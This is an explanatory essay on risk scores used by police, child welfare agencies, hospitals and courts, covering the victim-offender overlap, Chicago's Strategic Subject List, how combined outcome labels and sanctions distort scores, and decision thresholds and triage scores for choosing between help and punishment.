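# Risk scores that can lead to either help or punishment

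## Why the same people are flagged as in danger and as dangerous

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a specific outcome is, based on a person's records or words. Police forces score people on their chance of being involved in a shooting, child welfare agencies score families on the chance that a child will have to leave home, and hospitals score patients on their chance of an overdose. Staff use the scores to decide whom to look at first and, sometimes, what action to take.

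Many people with high scores are likely to suffer harm ("at risk"), many are likely to harm others ("risky"), and a good number are both. The same score can therefore lead to a visit from a counsellor or a police officer.

### From a score to a flag

To build a score, developers start with old records and choose an outcome label, the recorded event that the model learns to predict, such as a shooting, an arrest or a child's removal from home. The software finds which details in the records tended to come before that event, gives each a weight, and uses those weights to score new people. Upturn, in its account of Chicago's list of people at risk of shootings, quotes one of the researchers behind the list, who compared the method to the discovery that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, even though not every smoker gets it. The comparison explains the statistics well, but lung cancer happens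 to the smoker, whereas "involvement in a shooting" can mean being shot or shooting someone else.

An agency then needs a threshold, the score at or above which it takes or recommends an action. Anyone who reaches the threshold is flagged. Some software sorts messages or records into categories without scoring them, and raises a flag when it finds a match.

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people and flags the top 200. If 30 of them would go on to have the predicted outcome, the other 170 are false positives. A lower threshold would catch more of the people who would have the outcome, but it would usually produce more false positives too. These matter more when a flag leads to an arrest, which can make someone lose a job, than when it leads to an unneeded ten-minute call from a nurse.

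The same facts can suggest that a person is in danger, dangerous or both. A nineteen-year-old man with a gunshot wound on his hospital record and two arrests on his police record may soon be shot, or may shoot someone. A mother who has lost her flat, drinks heavily and has a two-year-old needs help, and the child may be unsafe with her. A patient with chronic back pain who collects opioids from three doctors may be close to an overdose or may be selling the pills, and his prescription record would look much the same either way. Companies that run AI chatbots face a similar problem when a user types something alarming and they must choose between referring the user to a crisis line and contacting the police.

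The two dangers combine differently in each case. The young man may be both victim and perpetrator, perhaps in a single evening. In the mother's file, the person in danger and the person who may be dangerous are different people. The patient's record has two competing explanations. Researchers have studied the young man's situation most closely.

### The victim-offender overlap

Victims and perpetrators of violence are largely the same people. Criminologists call this the victim-offender overlap. Berg and Schreck (2021), in *The Meaning of the Victim–Offender Overlap for Criminological Theory*, trace the early evidence to Marvin Wolfgang's 1958 study of homicides in Philadelphia. Wolfgang found that most of the victims had arrest records, often for violent crimes. Large surveys of crime victims, which began in the 1970s, showed that the overlap also exists outside poor city districts, contrary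 to what Wolfgang and his contemporaries had thought. Researchers have since found it in the general British population, among prisoners and in studies of aggression between preschool children. According to Berg and Schreck, a person's own offending predicts violent victimisation better than many of the factors in the main theories of crime.

Beckley, Caspi and colleagues (2017), in *The Developmental Nature of the Victim-Offender Overlap*, measured the overlap between victims and offenders among ordinary teenagers. They followed 2,232 twins born in England and Wales in 1994 and 1995. At eighteen, the twins described in an interview any crimes they had suffered since age twelve, and reported their own recent offences on a computer.

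| | Had offended | Had not offended |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a crime | 29% | 16% |
| Not a victim | 20% | 35% |

About 64% of the victims had also offended, against 37% of everyone else. If the two experiences were unrelated, about 22% of the group would have had both, but 29% did. The correlation was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is high for criminology, but more than a third of victims reported no offence. Offending included vandalism and theft as well as assault, and victimisation included online harassment, so these figures cannot be applied directly to people involved in shootings.

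*Lifetime Prevalence of Victimization and Perpetration as Related to Men’s Health*, a survey of male patients that asked only about violence, found a more lopsided overlap. Of the men surveyed, 25% had both suffered and committed violence, 18.6% had only suffered it, and about 5% had only committed it. More than four in five perpetrators had therefore been victims, while only a little over half of the victims had been perpetrators. *The Victim-Offender Overlap*, by the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, likewise reports that most offenders have been victims but that victims do not always become offenders. An agency that pursues perpetrators will therefore mostly be dealing with victims, and if it treats past injury as a warning sign, it will also flag many people who have never hurt anybody.

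The reason for the overlap is less clear. One explanation is that the same late nights, heavy drinking and company expose a person to both attack and chances to offend, and that impulsive people are worse at avoiding either. Childhood matters too. Beckley and colleagues counted adverse experiences such as abuse, bullying and a parent's addiction, and found that each additional one raised the odds of being both victim and offender, rather than only one, by roughly 12%. They also compared identical with non-identical twins, and attributed about 40% of the link between victimisation and offending to surroundings that twins share, such as family and neighbourhood, and 22% to genes, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

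Retaliation is another reason that victims and offenders are often the same people. In some places a man who does not hit back is seen as an easy target, so victims have a reason to become offenders. People who break the law are also attractive targets because they are unlikely to call the police. And many violent incidents begin as arguments in which, as Berg and Schreck point out, nobody could say at the start who would end up hurt. The police record shows who lost the fight, but that person may not be the one who tried to avoid it.

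A third explanation is that shootings cluster among people who know and resemble one another, so a person's friends can raise both his chance of being shot and his chance of shooting someone.

None of these explanations covers the whole pattern. When Beckley and colleagues adjusted for low self-control, the correlation between victimisation and offending shrank by only about 14%, and adjusting instead for a combined count of all their risk factors shrank it no more. Norms of honour raise both risks but do not explain the link between them, according to Berg and Schreck, and measures of lifestyle leave much of it unexplained. In *Reappraising and Redirecting Research on the Victim-Offender Overlap*, Berg and Mulford (2020) judged that the usefulness of some of the explanations was still in doubt. The link is hard to explain partly because surveys rarely establish whether the victimisation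 or the offending came first, and one person can be attacker and victim in the same fight.

The overlap also has limits. It is weaker in neighbourhoods with little poverty, and the link within a person's life fades with age. It largely disappears for people who are physically unable to offend, such as small children and the frailest of the elderly. Berg and Schreck leave child abuse and elder abuse out of their review because the victims have no real choice in what happens. *Victimization and Perpetration of Sexual Violence in College Men* points to evidence that people who suffer one kind of harm, such as sexual violence, are more likely to commit similar acts, but not harmful acts of every kind. The research is therefore useful for understanding the nineteen-year-old, but it gives no reason to see a two-year-old as dangerous, and it does not show whether patients who are close to an overdose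 tend to sell their pills.

### Help, pressure and punishment

Responses to a flag fall into three broad kinds. A supportive response is offered for the flagged person's benefit, and the person can refuse it without penalty. A sanction takes something away, such as liberty, custody of a child, medication or an account. Coercive help is between the two, and is a service that is offered under threat of a penalty or that exposes the person to enforcement.

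| | Supportive response | Coercive help | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young man, shot and arrested | A hospital worker offers counselling and help with finding a job | Police officers bring a similar offer together with a warning | Arrest |
| Mother in crisis | A family worker offers childcare | The mother must enter treatment or face a court case | Removal of the child |
| Pain patient | A doctor offers an overdose-reversal drug | The doctor keeps prescribing only if the patient takes regular urine tests | The doctor stops the prescription |

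Scores used only to help or only to punish are fairly easy to recognise. *A Case for Risk Stratification in Survivors of Firearm and Interpersonal Violence*, an example of the first kind, puts survivors' risk of another violent injury at one in four, and proposes scoring them in the emergency department so that hospital support programmes can give their few places to those most in need.

Cases between help and punishment are harder, as police home visits show. *Custom Notifications* (Kennedy and Friedrich, 2014), a guide to such visits in American cities, describes how the police and their partners pick out the few members of street groups who seem to be driving the violence, or who may be its next victims. Lawyers or officers work out what charges each man would face if he offended again. Then officers go to his home, often with a community leader or an outreach worker. They tell him that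 people want him alive and out of prison, give him a letter from the police chief about his legal position, and offer him services. Afterwards, the partners can record the visit in a database, along with his use of those services and any new offences, and use the database to follow through with sanctions.

One can read this as an offer of help and a separate, fair warning. The man is free to turn down the job training, and the threatened prosecution is for violence, not for turning it down. Kennedy and Friedrich want officers to sound respectful and matter-of-fact, which encourages that reading.

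English versions of the approach, known as focused deterrence, make the separation harder to maintain. In *Focused Deterrence Delivery Guidance*, Glendinning (2025) describes the people selected as often highly vulnerable, and links much of their violence to exploitation, victimisation or the need to protect themselves. She suggests the person's home as one place to make the first offer of support, but also lists extra police home visits among the consequences for further offending. The same person can therefore be visited at home first as an offer of help and later as a penalty.

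In some places, refusing help has also counted against people. *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence* (Brennan, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial under way at five English sites. Leicester's plan allowed enforcement against people who kept refusing support if concerns about serious violence also continued. Of the 1,077 people who had received the programme by the interim report, 29% accepted support and about 31% were referred for some form of enforcement; a person could be in both groups. In Coventry, staff worried about a participant who tended to get into trouble on weekend evenings, when his support worker was off duty, and neighbourhood officers began calling round to check on him. A participant elsewhere in the trial described police at his door after ten at night and concluded that "they're clearly trying to get me."

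*Coercive Offers* examines a definition from Steiner that separates offers from threats. Let *n* be how good the man's situation would be if nobody had visited, *a* how good it is if he does what the visitors ask, and *b* how good it is if he does not. Under this definition, a proposal is an offer when *a* > *b* = *n*, a threat when *n* > *a* > *b*, and a mixture, or "throffer", when *a* > *n* > *b*. The home visit looks like a throffer because the man gets job training if he cooperates and closer police attention if he does not. *Coercive Offers* rejects the definition as it stands, because an unwanted offer is still an offer, even though accepting it would be worse than declining. But comparing *b* with *n* is still useful, because if refusing leaves the man worse off than no visit would have, the response was not purely supportive.

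People disagree about *n*, the point of comparison. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that it can be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. If the police were going to watch the man anyway, declining leaves him no worse off than he would normally be. But if he is entitled to be left alone until he commits an offence, declining leaves him much worse off than he ought to be. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of the visit and still disagree about whether it is coercive. Calling it coercive also doesn't settle whether it is wrong, since on some accounts a legitimate threat, such as an officer's order to drop a gun, is coercive too.

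Coercive help may also work. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (2026), a systematic review that includes randomised trials, finds consistent evidence that such programmes reduce crime, but calls for more research on how. Fear of the police may have saved the life of a young man who would have ignored a leaflet about job training, but it may also have led another to stop going to the clinic after he saw a police car outside.

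A score of 87 does not determine whether a person gets a leaflet, a visit from an officer or an arrest. Who decides what a flag triggers? When software recommends actions as well as scoring people, what should it recommend for someone who may be in danger, dangerous, or both?

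## What the score predicts, and how victims and offenders end up in one number

What a high score means depends on which outcome developers train the model to predict. If they train it on shooting victims, a high score means that someone's record resembles those of past victims. If they train it on arrests for shootings, a high score means that the record resembles those of people the police arrested. They can also train it to predict either event, and then a high score does not show whether the person is likely to be shot or to be arrested for a shooting.

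Some labels also depend on officials' decisions. Unlike a gunshot wound, an arrest requires an official to act, and so does removal from home, the label used to train the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A model trained on such labels partly predicts what officials will do, and it can reproduce any tendency they have to treat some groups more harshly.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

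From 2012 until 2019, Chicago's police used a risk model built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The first five of its six versions produced the Strategic Subject List. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the model estimated a person's chance, over the next 18 months, of becoming a "party to violence", a label that covered both victims and offenders in shootings.

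The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a public dataset without names, lists eight inputs for the version that used arrests up to July 2016. Two count how often the person had been the victim of a shooting and how often they had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery. Three count the person's arrests for violence, for drugs and for unlawful use of a weapon. The others are age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation and whether the person's recent criminal activity was rising or falling. Race and sex were not inputs. An earlier version, which Upturn describes, also counted arrests alongside someone already involved in violence, and the last version dropped gang affiliation and drug arrests.

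The city put the results on a scale from 0 to 500 but kept the formula secret. *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (The New York Times, 2017) used the published data to estimate how much each input moved the score. Age mattered most. Each extra decade took off about 40 points, and nobody over 30 scored 480 or more. Past injuries from shootings and assaults counted for much more than arrests for weapons, drugs or domestic violence, and gang affiliation made almost no difference. A man with a score of 460 who was shot in April 2016 would probably have scored about 480 by July.

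The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, which came to almost 400,000 people by July 2018. It did not score victims it had never arrested, because only people it had arrested and fingerprinted had the identification number the system needed. The Chicago Office of Inspector General pointed out that a person arrested for speeding could have a score while a gunshot victim with no arrests had none. Because everyone on the list had an arrest record, it was easy to mistake for a list of offenders, even though injuries raised a score more than most kinds of arrest did.

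Shaquon Thomas, a rapper known as Young Pappy, had a score above 500, near the top of the list. The Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* reports that police first arrested him at 13 and that he had survived a shooting by 18. In May 2015, when he was 19, someone shot and killed him in what police called a running gang feud. Nobody could have told from the score alone whether he was more likely to kill someone or to be killed.

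### What a combined score hides

Suppose person A has a 28% chance of being shot in the next 18 months and a 2% chance of shooting someone. For person B the chances are reversed, and person C has a 16% chance of each.

| | Chance of being shot | Chance of shooting someone | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 2% | 29.4% |
| B | 2% | 28% | 29.4% |
| C | 16% | 16% | 29.4% |

If the two events are independent, A's chance of avoiding both is 0.72 × 0.98 = 0.7056, so A's chance of being "involved in a shooting" is 1 − 0.7056, or about 29.4%. B's chance is the same, and so is C's, at 1 − (0.84 × 0.84). An officer who sees only the combined score cannot tell the three apart. Yet among 100 people like A, about 28 would get shot and two would shoot someone, and among 100 people like B, about two would get shot and 28 would shoot someone.

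The events are not independent, since a man can shoot and be shot in the same fight. This hardly matters for A and B, because their combined chance must be between 28% and 30% however the events are related. C's combined chance could be anywhere from 16%, if both events always happen together, to 32%, if they never do.

Police records create a larger problem, because they capture victims much better than offenders. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports that police made an arrest in only 26% of Chicago's homicides and 5% of its non-fatal shootings in 2016. Suppose that police arrest one shooter in ten and never arrest the wrong person. B's 28% chance of shooting someone then becomes a 2.8% chance of appearing in the records as a shooter. A model trained on those records would give A a combined score of about 28% and B about 5%.

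With realistic records, then, a score based on a combined label mostly ranks people by their risk of becoming victims. Many of the people most likely to shoot someone may have low scores, and a commander who looks for shooters at the top of the list will find many people like A.

### A model that predicts only who gets shot

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used Chicago police data to predict who would suffer a gunshot injury or death in the next 18 months. They avoided using arrests as the outcome because police may be more likely to arrest some groups than others for the same conduct, and because no one has a complete record of shooters to check the predictions against. Gunshot victims are much easier to count because most go to hospital and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report firearm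 injuries to the police.

The team started with 12.7 million records from 1999 to 2019 and included almost 644,000 people, each with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the 50 months before a prediction. They calculated 1,411 inputs for each person, covering age, race, home area, past arrests and injuries, and the arrests and injuries of people involved in the same incidents. They trained the model on earlier periods and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018.

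Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 (16.6%) were shot, compared with 0.9% of everyone in the test and about 0.2% of all Chicagoans. The team also looked at the top 4,244 people, because the city had that many shooting victims in the period, and 486 of them were shot. Much simpler methods came fairly close. In a group of the same size chosen by an ordinary regression with only ten inputs, 419 people were shot.

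The predictions also matched actual risk fairly well on average for Black, white and Hispanic people, although the model somewhat overestimated the risk to Hispanic people with the highest scores. This is encouraging because Black Chicagoans appear in police data far more often than others, which could easily have led a model to exaggerate their risk. But Heller and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still rank individuals within a group wrongly.

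The scores are accurate on average but wrong about many individuals. Of the 500 people ranked highest, 417 were false positives. A third of the city's shooting victims had too little recent contact with the police to get a score, and most of the scored victims ranked below the top 4,244. There were almost no women in the top 4,244. Heller and colleagues could not test why, but they suggest that police data may be worse at predicting domestic shootings. A hospital or community programme that relied on the model alone would miss most of the people it is meant to protect.

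### Facts that point both ways

Even with a clearer label, the same input can indicate both that a person needs protection and that he may hurt others. Someone's past injuries are a reason to protect him, but they also raise his predicted chance of hurting others, because of the victim-offender overlap. Similarly, an arrest record looks like evidence against a person, but it also helps find people who are in danger themselves. When Heller and colleagues removed people's own arrests from the inputs, the number of victims among the 4,244 people ranked highest fell from 486 to 432.

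Youth is the best-studied example of a fact that can count for or against a person. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Because its developer keeps the formula secret, they took the violent reoffending scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and measured how well other facts about the defendants explained the differences in scores.

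Age alone explained 57% of the variation in the scores. Criminal history and the current charge together explained about 20%, and race and sex about 10%. After Stevenson and Slobogin accounted for everything else in their data, age still explained another 48 percentage points of the variation, though some of this may be the effect of facts they lacked, such as unemployment. Age mattered less in COMPAS's score for reoffending of any kind, where it explained 27%. These percentages describe differences between defendants, not how much of any one person's score comes from age.

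Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants who could plausibly get the same risk score for violence. James is 18 and is charged with marijuana possession. He has another possession charge pending and has missed one court date. Carl is 40 and is charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. The equal scores may be accurate, because violent crime falls steeply with age.

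But the two men do not deserve the same blame. American courts often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people have less self-control and more capacity to change. Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a court could logically count youth as both lowering blame and raising risk. They object when a judge takes "high risk" as a judgement of James's character, without knowing that it mostly reflects his age, and so blames him for being 18. They suggest printing the three most influential factors next to the score. That would help a judge who has to weigh both blame and danger, but the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

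Mental illness can also count both for and against a person. In *Huckaby v. Florida*, the trial court treated the defendant's serious mental illness as a reason for leniency, but it counted the gruesomeness of his crime against him and sentenced him to death. Florida's Supreme Court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the gruesomeness was a direct result of the illness. Risk tools can hide this double use, since a diagnosis that would lead a doctor to offer treatment and a judge to reduce blame may also add points for dangerousness.

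### How a sanction can raise the next score

Risk models use the records that sanctions leave. *Young and Dangerous* quotes Melissa Hamilton, who argued in 2015 that statistical risk assessment had amplified the impact of criminal records. Chicago's models counted arrests even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that treating arrests and convictions differently would have lowered some people's scores, or even removed them. It also noted that people who had received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

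Two 20-year-olds might have the same history and the same score. Officers watch the first closely and arrest him for carrying a gun. The second starts a job and counselling. When the department next updates its scores, the first man's goes up. The second man's barely changes, because none of the eight inputs recorded jobs or counselling. It would fall only gradually, as he got older and the trend in his recent activity improved. Both men may have been carrying guns all along, but only the first has a new arrest on file.

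A record of past help can also count against people. The HCR-20, a checklist clinicians use to assess the risk of violence, includes failed treatment as a risk factor, and COMPAS uses a history of noncompliance. According to Stevenson and Slobogin, the developer of COMPAS acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision can get a medium or high score for violence without a single arrest for a violent offence. There is a case for counting these things, since someone who abandons treatment may well be more dangerous than someone who completes it. But if dropping out of a service can raise a person's score and bring a sanction closer, the service is no longer purely supportive, and it may be safer for that person never to start.

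Punishment may raise the real risk as well as the recorded one. Laufer's undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2019), found signs in Philadelphia court records that imprisonment led to more convictions later, even after adjusting for the usual risk factors. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because judges may have imprisoned people for reasons that were not in the records. Later convictions also reflect what police and prosecutors do as well as how people behave.

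Laufer adapts a mathematical model called Pólya's urn to study repeated risk assessments. In the standard version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, drawing red first raises the chance of red on the next draw from one half to two thirds. The first few draws can permanently affect the mix of colours. Similarly, if each "high risk" decision makes the next one more likely, two people who start alike can end up with very different scores.

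A score can rise for good reason. An arrest for a shooting is real evidence, and imprisonment can prevent crimes while the person is locked up. Whether errors persist depends partly on which outcome the model is trained to predict. Suppose police in one district start arresting many young men for minor offences that have nothing to do with shootings. If developers retrain the model to predict who will be shot, those arrests will be weaker predictors than before and will get less weight. If they retrain it to predict arrests, the new arrests may still look like good predictors, because men the police watch closely are more likely to be arrested again.

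### Would separate labels solve the problem?

An agency could calculate two scores, one for being shot and one for shooting someone, which would show how A and B differ. It could also give the victim score to a hospital programme and withhold it from detectives. The Chicago Office of Inspector General similarly recommended that the rules for responding to a score in any future programme take into account whether it points to a likely victim, a likely offender or both.

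The score for offenders would be much less trustworthy, however, because so few shootings lead to an arrest. Tools for predicting offences can also disagree about the same person. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes an American defendant, Gordon, whom two tools assessed for the risk of another sexual offence. One put him in the highest of its three categories, and the other, which had five, rated him an average risk. Greene and colleagues argue that developers make many reasonable choices about data and methods, and that these choices can give the same person quite different scores. Predicting offending separately would avoid confusing offenders with victims, but these other problems would remain.

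Separate scores would also flag many of the same people. Heller and colleagues checked what else happened to the people whom their model ranked most likely to get shot:

| Over the next 18 months | Among the top 500 | Among the top 4,244 | Top 4,244 as a share of all such people in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were shot | 83 | 486 | 17% |
| Were arrested for a shooting | 32 | 162 | 27% |

The 4,244 people with the highest scores were only 1.3% of the people in the test. Nobody had trained the model to find shooters, but this group included a larger share of the people arrested for shootings than of the victims. Part of the reason may be that police find it easier to arrest people they already know. Even so, a department that received only the victim scores would have a list with an unusually high number of suspected shooters, and it could be tempted to use it as a list of suspects.

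The top 500 would still make a poor list of suspects. Police arrested only 32 of them for a shooting, though an unknown number of the other 468 may have shot someone without being caught. Heller and colleagues say their results give no basis for treating the risk of being shot and the risk of shooting someone as interchangeable, and they argue against using the predictions to direct policing.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) reports that the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List predicted only who would become a homicide victim. Its two inputs were how many of a person's co-arrestees had later died by homicide, and how many of the people arrested with those co-arrestees had. The police nevertheless regarded the 426 people on that list as "persons of interest".

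A combined label, on the other hand, can lead to help. READI Chicago, the programme Bhatt and colleagues studied, used a model that predicted whether a man would become a victim of gun violence or be arrested for it. Outreach workers offered the men it selected an 18-month job and therapy, and nobody passed information about them to the police.

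## Why a score cannot say which response is right

Even with a perfectly accurate score for a clearly defined outcome, an agency would still have to decide how to respond. If a young man has a 30% chance of being involved in a shooting over the next 18 months, an agency could offer him a job and therapy, as READI Chicago did, or try to have him detained. To choose, it has to weigh the harm or waste each response would cause if he was never going to be involved in a shooting, and consider whether either would change what happens to him.

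### The threshold for acting

Doctors face a similar problem when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold to medicine in 1975. The threshold is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat.

The same calculation works for any flag. Let *p* be the probability that the person will have the predicted outcome if nobody acts. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting if the person would have had the outcome, and *C* the net cost of acting if the person would not. The expected benefit is then *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, so acting is worthwhile when

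*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. A risk score can supply *p*, but *B* and *C* must come from elsewhere. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold in the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*C*), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost.

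Thresholds in medicine vary widely for this reason. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very likely. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they give the patient chemotherapy.

Suppose either response to the young man would prevent the shooting, a benefit of 10. An unneeded offer of help does a harm of 1, because it wastes some time and money, and an unneeded detention does a harm of 40.

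| Response | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Expected value at a score of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 | 1 | 1/11, or about 9% | 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 |
| Sanction | 10 | 40 | 40/50, or 80% | 3 − 28 = −25 |

His score is high enough for help and far too low for detention.

These values are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. Someone who puts the benefit of preventing a shooting at 100 would get thresholds of about 1% for help and 29% for detention, and the young man would be above both. But the formula compares each response only with doing nothing. At a benefit of 100, help has an expected value of 29.3 and detention has an expected value of 2, so help is still much better. An agency that detains everyone above its detention threshold would detain him anyway.

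The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect. If the young man accepts counselling, he gets much of the benefit and bears much of the burden. If a court detains him, other people may be safer, but he loses his liberty. Many people would refuse to detain someone who has not committed an offence, however large the net gain.

### Which mistakes to look for

With the original values, missing someone whom help would have saved is as bad as making ten unneeded offers of help. One unneeded detention is as bad as missing four people. An agency that offers help should therefore worry mostly about the people it misses, and one that imposes sanctions should worry mostly about false positives.

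*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) applies this distinction in software that checks whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Early users complained that the software offered many measures of fairness but no guidance on which to use, so the team added a "fairness tree", a flowchart that starts with what the agency intends to do. The tree leads to measures of false positives if the action could hurt people, and to measures of people the model missed if the action is meant to help.

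Saleiro and colleagues used the software on a model for a large American city, which wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to return to the criminal justice system within six months. The model ranked about 400,000 people who had repeated contact with the system. In tests, 73% of its top 150 returned, compared with 43% of those the city would have chosen by counting past contacts and 4.4% of people chosen at random.

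About 40 of the 150 were false positives. Saleiro and colleagues set them aside, reasoning that extra assistance would not hurt them, and looked at the people the model had not selected. Among those, 6% of people aged 18 to 25 returned, compared with 3% of people aged 36 to 55, and 5.6% of Black people returned, compared with 3.5% of white people. The model was therefore missing more young people and more Black people who could have used the help.

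If the city had wanted the list for detention, the 40 false positives would have been the main concern. The list is right about nearly three in four of the 150 people on it, but with the invented values above, detaining them all would produce a net loss of about 500, while helping them all would produce a net benefit of about 1,060.

The tree is harder to use for coercive help. Unneeded help is harmless only if people are free to refuse it and the flag is not used elsewhere. Leicester's plan allowed enforcement against some people who kept refusing support, so a false positive could have led to a penalty. An agency with such a plan should check for both false positives and false negatives. Saleiro and colleagues checked for both in a model that flagged police officers at risk of harmful encounters with the public. The department could then send those officers for training or counselling.

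### When the action may not work

So far, *B* has been based on the assumption that the action works. But a high chance of being shot is a reason to offer someone a job only if the job would lower that chance. The difference an action makes to a person's outcome is called its treatment effect. Calculating it requires the person's risk under each possible response and under no action.

Here are two imaginary men with the same risk score:

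| | Risk with no action | Risk with help | Risk with detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Leo | 30% | 28% | 15% |

Sam gets into fights because he has no work and spends his days on a street corner. A job would take him away from it, and detention would make it harder for him to find one. Leo is part of a feud that a job would not end, but detention would keep him out of it while he was locked up.

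Suppose again that preventing a shooting has a value of 10, and that help imposes a burden of 1 and detention a burden of 40, now on everyone who receives them. Help lowers Sam's risk by 20 percentage points, a benefit of 2, so it is worth offering to him. It lowers Leo's risk by only 2 points, a benefit of 0.2, so it is not worth offering to him. Detention lowers Leo's risk by 15 points, but that benefit is only 1.5, far below the burden of 40. Detaining him would be justified only if preventing a shooting had a value of more than 40/0.15, or about 267. A sanction can therefore reduce risk without being the right response.

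The baseline risk still matters because it limits how much an action can achieve. No programme can lower a 30% risk by more than 30 percentage points, and someone with a 1% risk has almost nothing to gain. A risk score can therefore rule out people who do not need help, but it cannot show which people with high scores would benefit.

Nobody can check the table directly either, because if Sam takes the job, no one will see what would have happened without it. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) points out that this also makes such programmes hard to audit. Records can show whether a man was shot, but not whether help would have saved him, so an auditor cannot count how often a programme passed over people it could have helped.

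### The triage score

American judges have to decide whether to release defendants before trial or demand cash bail, and many of them see a risk score first. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, argue that such a score covers only half of what a judge needs to know, because it estimates the chance of a new arrest if the judge releases the defendant without bail. They divide defendants into four types according to what would happen under each decision:

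| Type | If released without bail | If the judge demands bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Bail prevents an arrest only for preventable defendants, and it causes one for backlash defendants. A risk score cannot separate preventable defendants from hopeless ones, because both would be arrested again if released. It also cannot separate safe defendants from backlash defendants. A triage score would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each of the four types.

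Someone then has to put a value on each decision for each type, which makes eight values. These values can reflect regret over what would have happened under the other decision. If a judge demands bail and no arrest follows, the result looks the same for a safe defendant and a preventable one. But the safe defendant paid or sat in jail for nothing, so the judge can give bail a lower value for that type.

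Nobody can tell which type a defendant is. Suppose that, in a group of 100 defendants, 30 would be arrested again if the judge released them all, and 30 would be if the judge demanded bail from them all. A group of 30 hopeless and 70 safe defendants would produce these arrest rates, and bail would make no difference to anyone's chance of arrest. The same rates could also come from a group of 30 preventable, 30 backlash and 40 safe defendants, in which bail would change the outcome for 60 people.

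Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the value of a decision to be the sum of two separate parts, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened otherwise. Both versions of the group then get the same total, and a researcher needs only the arrest rates under each decision, not the mix of types. However, this restriction prevents a judge from giving extra weight to a particular combination, such as an arrest that would not have happened without bail.

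They tried the method on a randomised trial in four Utah counties, using data on 9,855 cases, limited to each person's first arrest in the study. Some of the files given to judges included the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common risk tool based on age and criminal history. Judges were generally harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of cases without the recommendation and 46.1% of cases with it, they demanded cash bail although the tool favoured release.

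The trial also shows why raw figures can mislead. In some cases, the judge did not see the tool's recommendation. Among defendants in those cases whom the tool would have released, 9.8% of those the judge released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who had to post bail. Bail may have made new arrests more likely, or judges may have recognized the riskier defendants and required bail from them. Utah's judges made these decisions from files, without a hearing, so Imai and colleagues could obtain and adjust for everything the judges had seen.

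Imai and colleagues found that whether the tool improved decisions depended on the values they chose. The more heavily they penalized cash bail, the more often decisions made with the tool were better than those made without it, mainly because judges who saw it demanded bail less often. Under some values, the best policy also used much less bail than a policy based on risk alone. Imai and colleagues did not build a triage score for any court, and they leave the choice of values to the decision-makers.

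### High risk does not always mean high benefit

A risk score would be enough to choose who gets an action if the people at highest risk also gained the most from it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where they may not. One is supervised release, which lets defendants go home before trial under certain conditions. It came with counsellors and social services in a pilot in Queens, New York, but meant electronic monitoring in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Courts use the same risk predictions to recommend supervised release and to decide on detention.

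For a time, Cook County recommended supervision for defendants whose PSA scores were above set thresholds. Liu and colleagues estimated how much supervision reduced missed court dates. The effect was somewhat larger for people at higher risk, which supports the county's approach. But it was also larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants, so people with similar risk could face the same surveillance but benefit by quite different amounts. Liu and colleagues warn that the estimates are too rough to settle policy, but argue that anyone who wants closer scrutiny of high-risk people should defend it on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

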